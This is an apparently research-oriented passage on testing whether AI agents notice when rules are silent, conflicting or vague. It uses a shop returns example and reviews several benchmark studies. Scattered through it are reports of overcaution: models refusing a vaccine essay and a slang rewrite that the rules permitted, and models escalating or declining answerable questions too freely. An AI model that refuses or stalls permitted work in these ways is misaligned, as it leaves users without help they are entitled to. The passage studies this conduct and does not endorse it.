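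Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection to majority votes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which concerns labelling AI outputs as safe or unsafe. Annotators may disagree because somebody misunderstood the task, which calls for better training; because the policy is ambiguous, which calls for a clearer one; or because they have different values, which calls for deliberation. A majority vote treats all three alike. At the returns desk, annotators might disagree because one of them overlooked a rule, because they read the word "used" differently, or because they differ on how generous the shop ought to be in case E.

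*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Annotators labelled how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. In one round they explained each label, and in the next they judged whether each pair of label and explanation was valid. A label with an invalid explanation counts as an error, while different labels with valid explanations count as real disagreement. GPT-4 spotted errors better than the other automatic methods but worse than people.

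This method would suit coverage labels, because each already comes with a rule or word and an amendment that a second annotator can check. Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, so they prefer to infer each annotator's personal policy from the labels. That problem is serious for anyone studying what annotators were thinking, but it matters less here, because "R2 and R3 clash and nothing ranks them" is a claim about the rules, which a colleague can check regardless of how the annotator reached it.

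Confirming a suggested ambiguity may also be easier than working out its consequences. When Borkakoty and colleagues had a model propose ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, two experts who checked the proposals agreed 84.62% of the time. Agreement was far lower when annotators (three according to the paper's appendix, two according to its main text) marked every plausible outcome for ten tasks. Their choices matched exactly in only 10% of comparisons, and on average they shared 46% of the outcomes that either had chosen. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and people who check a model's suggestions may accept some they would not have made themselves.

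Annotators who are uncertain may also need different help from those who disagree with each other. Dong and colleagues describe a method by Chen and Zhang (2023) that measures one person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. Both problems decreased when uncertain annotators received more context and those who disagreed had a discussion. Giving everyone the same help tended to reduce one problem but increase the other.

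### Disagreement between models

Testers could save labour by using models to find the problem cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing a task as instructed and serving the interests of a business. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores.

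They then tested five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour. Three judge models decided whether each answer complied. All five models failed together on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues take such failures as a sign of a defect in the specification, since at least one of five very different answers should be acceptable if the rules are clear.

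Counting failures is a sensible way to find cases worth reading, but it doesn't identify the kind of defect. The judges could call an answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the count combines the last two. An answer that plainly breaks a clear rule therefore counts the same as one the rules don't settle.

Zhang and colleagues found out what was wrong by reading individual cases, including two in which the models disagreed strongly. In the first, helping with a risky request that might be legitimate research would break the safety rules, while refusing would break the instruction to "assume best intentions". This looks like a rule conflict. In the second, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, it was unclear what counts as an "objective point of view", which suggests vague application.

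The judges also disagreed with one another. Pairs gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. This is a case of vague application because it is unclear whether leaving something out counts as inaccurate.

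In another case, a model refused to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into modern slang. Gemini 2.5 Pro defended the refusal with a provision that lets the assistant push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet cited one that lets the assistant transform text the user supplies. An annotator would have to read both provisions to tell whether this is a rule conflict. If they only give permission, the model may either rewrite the text or decline, and the case is governed.

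Agreement between models can also hide a defect. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the refusals fit the specification's requirement for factual accuracy but violate its statement that no topic is off limits. Testers who use disagreement to choose which cases to label should therefore also label a random sample of cases on which the models agree.

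## What a single "uncovered" score hides about an agent

A test with only coarse labels gives each agent one detection score, which is the share of uncovered cases where the agent signals that the rules do not settle the matter. Suppose a test has 100 uncovered cases, and two agents, P and Q, detect the following numbers of each kind.

| Kind | Cases | P detects | Q detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule silence | 60 | 57 (95%) | 36 (60%) |
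| Rule conflict | 20 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |
| Vague application | 20 | 11 (55%) | 16 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |

Both agents score 70%, although P misses nine conflicts out of ten and Q misses only one. A company that assembled its policy from several departments' documents should prefer Q, while one with a short, consistent policy and customers who make many different kinds of requests might do better with P.

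The score also depends on the mix of cases the testers write. If another team writes 20 silent, 60 conflicting and 20 vague cases, and the agents detect each kind at the same rates as before, P scores 36% and Q scores 82%. The overall score is the sum of w × d over the kinds, where d is the agent's detection rate for a kind and w is that kind's share of the uncovered cases. Only d describes the agent, because the testers choose w. They may well choose many silent cases, since these are the easiest to invent.

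Giving each kind equal weight would remove the effect of the mix. P would then score 53% and Q 77% on both tests. But readers still couldn't tell from the 53% that P hardly ever notices a conflict, so testers should publish the separate rates.

### What to measure

The detection rate for each kind should appear with the number of cases. P's 2 out of 20, for example, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30% for the true rate.

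Agents also need a way to signal that a case is unsettled. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models worked from a memory that held an outdated, wrong value. The leading models never confidently gave that value when they could answer in free text. When the answer form required a number, they gave the outdated value in 72% to 100% of runs. If a returns desk's software accepted only "refund" or "refuse", any agent using it would appear unable to recognise gaps in the rules.

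Testers should also report false alarms, as the share of governed cases that the agent declares unsettled. An agent can raise all its detection rates just by escalating more often. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates this from a real improvement by measuring sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate to the matching point on a normal curve. An agent that goes from 70% detection with 10% false alarms to 90% detection with 30% false alarms has a d′ of 1.81 both times. It is no better at telling unsettled cases from governed ones and only needs less evidence to declare a case unsettled.

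Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, found this pattern in real models. He planted sixteen contradictions between distant sections of four long documents and prepared clean versions without them. In one contract, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration and another sent termination disputes to a Tokyo court. Five copies of a model each reviewed part of a document, and their reviews went into a single report. Across Anthropic models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the newer ones missed fewer contradictions but raised more false alarms on the clean documents. Fukui attributes both changes to a lower threshold for reporting, though he chose this analysis after seeing the data.

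False alarms are a problem with recent models. The questions in *EarthRecord* (2026) are about four decades of satellite images, and a model may answer "insufficient evidence". Ten models did so in at least 30 of the 36 runs where that was correct. Three of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, would rank near the top if scored on detection alone. But they also gave this answer in 30% to 43% of runs on recognition questions that did have an answer, mostly without viewing an image. GPT-6.1 Terra declined 28 of these questions every time, and Opus 5.5 always answered 15 of those 28 correctly.

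Kind identification is the share of detected cases in which the agent also gives the correct reason. It also needs a separate figure for each kind. If P explained every escalation with "no rule covers this", it would be correct in 57 of its 70 detections, or 81%, without recognising any conflict or vague term.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), a study of ambiguous software requirements, models were much better at noticing a problem than at finding it.

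| Ambiguity | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 40.9% | 11.1% |
| Syntactic | 43.7% | 13.7% |
| Semantic | 24.7% | 12.5% |
| Vagueness | 38.8% | 11.1% |

Models detected semantic ambiguity least often but located it more often than they located vagueness, so the types rank differently by detection than by location. The models also struggled to tell ambiguous requirements from clear but complicated ones, and tended to flag too many requirements as ambiguous.

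Cases of defeated purpose should stay out of the overall detection score, because the rules give an answer in them. For case E, testers should record whether the agent gave the response the shop expects and whether it pointed out that the refusal serves no purpose. Escalation alone is weak evidence of the second, since some models escalate very freely, as GPT-4.1-mini did in GAIN.

### Escalating for the wrong reason

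An agent that sends case C, the used and defective kettle, to the manager would get the same mark whatever its reason. It may have noticed that R2 forbids the refund and R3 requires it. Or it may have escalated because few people return a kettle they have boiled every day for ten days, or because the customer sounded angry.

Testers can tell them apart with matched cases. They write two versions of a case that differ in one rule, or in a word or two of the description, so that the rules settle one version but not the other.

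| Unsettled version | Change | Settled version |
|---|---|---|
| Used, defective kettle, day 10 | Add "R3 takes priority over R2" | Refund |
| Shoes worn indoors for one evening, day 10 | Add "Items worn only indoors count as unused" | Refund |
| Used kettle without defects, day 10, R2 deleted | Restore R2 | No refund |

Case E has a similar partner case in which the shop was open on day 30. The rules forbid a refund in both, but refusing one serves the purpose of R4 only in the partner case.

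In the first three pairs, the customer says the same thing in both versions, so an agent that escalates because of her story will escalate both. Testers can score by pair, giving credit only if the agent signals the gap in one version and decides the other correctly. An agent that always escalates then scores 0%, and one that escalates at random with probability p scores at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

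A longer policy might itself change what the agent does, so the pair also needs a version with an irrelevant addition. "R1 takes priority over R4" would work, because R1 applies only up to day 30 and R4 only afterwards, so they never apply at the same time. An agent that stops escalating case C when the policy includes this sentence is reacting to the presence of a ranking without checking which rules it ranks.

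*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a similar control for checking answer keys. A judge model lists the rules that an expected answer needs, the researchers delete those rules, and the judge decides again whether the answer follows. They also delete the same number of random rules. If the answer still follows after the random deletions but not after the targeted ones, it depends on the listed rules. Testers could use targeted deletions to turn governed cases into unsettled ones, but they would have to check the results by hand, because the judge sees the expected answer and may justify it with something that isn't in the rules. A deletion can also leave a vague term that bears on the case when the testers wanted the rules not to address it at all.

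Choi and colleagues used the opposite design, keeping the gap fixed and changing the scenario. For each gap in the airline and retail policies, they wrote a simplified task, one with a different customer, and one with distractions such as an unrelated request. An agent that understands the gap should recognise it in all three.

Experiments on unanswerable questions suggest that the story around a question affects whether models decline it. Each question in *DeclineCraft* (2026) opens with a short scenario about a player. Without the scenario, ten models correctly declined 57.4% of unanswerable questions instead of 50.9%, and they attempted almost the same share of the answerable ones. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) distinguishes between declining a question that has a right answer and answering one that doesn't. It gives models a multiple-choice question with the right answer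 among the options, then the same question with that answer replaced by another wrong one.

### Missing and contradictory facts in tax cases

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, give the clearest evidence that an agent can handle one kind of defect well and another poorly. They started with 91 short cases that each ask how much US federal income tax somebody owes. In 78 variants they removed a number that the calculation needs, such as the taxpayer's income. In 108 others they added a sentence that contradicts a stated fact, such as one saying that a couple who filed jointly also filed separately that year. Six models received the statute and the case, and had to return an amount, or "null" if the facts did not determine one.

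Accuracy in the table is the share of unaltered cases in which the model's answer was within 10% of the correct amount. "Original answer" means the model gave the amount that was correct before the change, within the same margin. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Fact missing: abstains | Fact missing: original answer | Contradiction: abstains | Contradiction: original answer | Contradiction: flags it when asked to check |
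|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 74.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4 | 27.4 | 0.9 | 14.8 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 76.2 | 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4 | 67.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.7 | 59.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 22.5 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 43.2 | 7.4 | 77.2 |

The four most accurate models abstained on at most 15% of the contradictions and usually gave the answer they would have given without the added sentence. If the testers had pooled all 186 defective cases, Gemini would have scored 41%, which is far from both its 92% on missing facts and its 5% on contradictions.

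When a fact is missing, abstention is a better measure of detection than how rarely a model gives the original answer, because a model can hardly work out the right tax on an income it hasn't been told, whether or not it notices the gap. Qwen abstained on only 27% of these cases and answered $0 on 47%.

The models could detect most of the contradictions. In a separate call, Sadowski and Chudziak asked each model only to label the case as sound, missing a fact or contradictory. The four accurate models labelled 75% to 83% of the contradictions correctly. Asking for the amount three times and looking for disagreement revealed only 11% to 35% of them. When a program replaced the answer with "null" whenever the check reported a contradiction, abstention on contradictions rose to between 71% and 83% across all six models. This lowered accuracy on the unaltered cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

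The checking results also show why it helps to ask an agent for the kind of defect. Across the six models, the check gave these labels:

| Label from the check | Contradictory cases | Unaltered cases |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 77% | 2.5% |
| Missing fact | 16% | 80% |
| Sound | 7% | 17.5% |

If the models had only been asked "Is anything wrong with this case?", they would have detected 93% of the contradictions but raised false alarms on 82.5% of the unaltered cases. That gives a d′ of about 0.5, so the answer would be almost useless. Counting only the label "contradiction" gives a d′ of about 2.7. Some of the false alarms may be the testers' fault, since the original cases leave out facts that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age.

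Even cases labelled "contradiction" vary in difficulty. The four accurate models caught 95% to 97% of conflicts about how a couple files, 78% to 83% of those about marital status, and only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. Saying that a person "has a child" and "has no dependants" may not be a contradiction, because a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions. The test had 49 cases about marital status and 21 about dependants. If those numbers had been swapped, GPT-5 mini's rate would have fallen from 77% to 64%.

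All these defects are in the facts, and the tax rules never change. The results therefore don't show how often the models would notice silence, conflict or vagueness in a policy. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that a missing number stops the calculation, while two competing facts allow it to continue with one of them. Two conflicting rules might also allow an agent to continue, since it can apply either one, but tax cases with clear rules don't test this. Sadowski and Chudziak also acknowledge a confound in the comparison. They removed only numbers and contradicted only categories such as marital status, so the models may have reacted to the type of fact as well as the type of defect.

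### When every conflict has the same answer

A benchmark can label a kind of case and still not measure whether a system detects that kind. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tests a system that finds the relevant policy for a language model and checks the model's citations. The system has an optional program, the controller, that can replace the model's decision with one based on fixed rules. The correct decision in each of the benchmark's 600 cases is "not allowed", "conditional" or "needs review". All 150 cases about conflicting policies have "needs review" as the correct decision.

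| Cases | Accuracy without the controller | Accuracy with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Policy questions (150) | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Compliance (150) | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Risk classification (150) | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Policy conflict (150) | 40.7% | 100% |
| All (600) | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| All except policy conflict (450) | 58.2% | 48.2% |

The controller gained 59.3 points on conflicts because its rules strongly favour escalating them. A program that answered "needs review" to everything would also score 100% on these cases without reading the policy. The controller's overall advantage on the benchmark comes from these cases, and without them it lowers accuracy by ten points. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report this and recommend using such a controller only where the policy is explicit.

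The same weakness affects the study's measure of whether cases reach a human reviewer. According to the answer key, 453 of the 600 cases need review. A program that sent every case to review would catch all 453 and be right 75.5% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, would be 0.860, higher than the 0.855 achieved by the best of the study's thirteen methods.

The test needs cases in which two policies seem to clash but a ranking resolves the clash, so that the correct decision is sometimes "not allowed" or "conditional". Adding more conflicts that all have the same answer wouldn't help. The test should also require the agent to name the two conflicting policies, because an agent that escalates everything couldn't do so.

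### When one task has several defects

Borkakoty and colleagues built the return tasks in DRIP-R to be ambiguous. For each task, they drew two or three products at random and had a model write a return request whose outcome depended on at least one ambiguous clause in Amazon's policy. They reduced 500 such tasks to 40, checked them by hand, and paired each with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios.

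Four models handled every scenario, with seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a refusal, escalation and the customer giving up. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and all four reached different outcomes in 13.3%. Part of this disagreement arises because each model varies between runs. When the same scenario was repeated, two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, and two runs of gpt-oss-120b only 28.6%. The simulated customer's replies also varied from run to run.

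Such disagreement is good evidence that the clauses allow several decisions, but it doesn't measure whether models detect the ambiguity, because a model could classify "unused condition" as unclear and still choose a refund. The agents escalated in only 16% of conversations, although every task was ambiguous.

We also can't tell from these tasks which type of ambiguity causes the most trouble, because each task contains almost three types on average. "Coordination ambiguity" is doubt about how a list of conditions fits together, for example whether an item without its tags loses the whole refund or part of it. It occurs in 85% of the tasks, as does vagueness, so at least 70% must contain both. Borkakoty and colleagues found that the agents' final decisions fell furthest short of their earlier reasoning in tasks where coordination ambiguity was the main type. But most of these tasks also had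 a vague term, so the vague term or the combination might be responsible. Their control run doesn't separate the types because it resolved all the ambiguities at once. Separating them in a task with three ambiguities would take eight versions, one for each combination of resolved and unresolved clauses.

*RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It took simple rules and made each one harder in five rounds, for instance by adding an exception, a priority or an incompatible consequence. Eleven models then had to apply such rules to scenarios, and correctly applied 42.7% of the rules with a conflict and 34.6% of those with an exception. Each rule also contains the changes from its other rounds, so the difference may not come from the exception. And every scenario has a reference answer, so the test measures whether models can apply complicated rules and gives no credit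 for noticing that the rules leave a question open.

### Results by category in other tests

The largest test of whether models know when to hold back uses a coarse label. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and marked each question only for whether the model should abstain. They then grouped the datasets into six categories:

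- the answer is unknown;
- the question rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary detail;
- it is unclear what the user wants.

None of these is about rules, though the lack of a necessary detail corresponds closely to a missing fact.

The models, now old, had similar averages. GPT-4o abstained on 69% of the questions where it should have, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 67%, and both o1 and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 66%. Results for individual datasets ranged from nearly perfect on questions nobody can answer to almost zero on medical questions without the patient's details. o1 did better than GPT-4o on two datasets with false premises, despite its lower average.

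Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive versions of one model and found that further training improved abstention in most categories but worsened it when the context lacked a detail. A developer who watched only the average could have missed this. In *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), a method for improving abstention still left a large difference between categories, with accuracy of 64% to 72% on questions with unknown answers and 17% to 42% on questions without enough context.

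Missing details are not always the hardest category. *ClarEval* (2026) reports that coding agents readily noticed missing information in a request but struggled to recognise vague terms such as "fast" or "user-friendly". This is probably because an agent can't proceed with a programming task without certain information, but it can always write something it considers fast. That would also fit Sadowski and Chudziak's explanation of the tax results.

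Fukui's test comes closest of these to rule conflict, because two contradictory sections of a document resemble two rules that clash. It also shows that the way engineers assemble an agent can affect one kind of uncovered case in particular. Every model that could find the contradictions when it read a whole document lost at least two thirds of that ability when five copies each read part of it. In a follow-up on two of the documents, Opus 4.7 fell from 87.5% to 15%. A copy that sees only one of two conflicting sections can't detect the conflict. Dividing up a policy would probably do less harm to an agent's ability to detect vague application, because a vague term is visible in a single clause. If a test contained few conflicts, a single "uncovered" score would barely change when an agent lost the ability to find them.

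### When a coarse label is enough

A company may have good reason not to care why a case is unsettled. If the desk must hand every such case to a manager who reads the whole file, P's detection of a silent case is worth as much as Q's detection of a conflict. The mix of kinds stops being a problem if the testers draw cases at random from real requests. A score of 70% then means the manager will see about 70% of the cases that need a manager, which is what the company wants to know.

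Coarse labels also take less work. With 100 uncovered cases and a score of 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Measuring silence, conflict and vague application separately with the same precision would take about 300 cases, and a fourth kind would take another 100. If only one unsettled request in twenty involves a conflict, testers would have to collect about 2,000 unsettled requests to find 100 conflicts. AbstentionBench could combine datasets whose creators had never agreed on categories because its label was simple. Annotators may also agree that a case is uncovered but disagree about why.

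This defence fails when the kinds call for different responses. If a date is missing, the agent should ask the customer rather than the manager. In case E, it may have to refuse the refund and add a note. The defence also fails when the company changes its policy. Merging two departments' rules, for example, could create many conflicts at a desk that had hardly any, and P's 70% would no longer hold.

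Testers who write their own cases can usually publish the coarse score as the headline and the rates by kind beneath it, much as Cao recommends separate scores for tasks with and without loopholes. Someone who creates a gap by deleting R2, or a conflict by removing a ranking, already knows the kind and can record it without extra work. Small groups of cases are enough to reveal large differences. With only 20 conflicts each, P's true detection rate is very probably below 31% and Q's above 69%.
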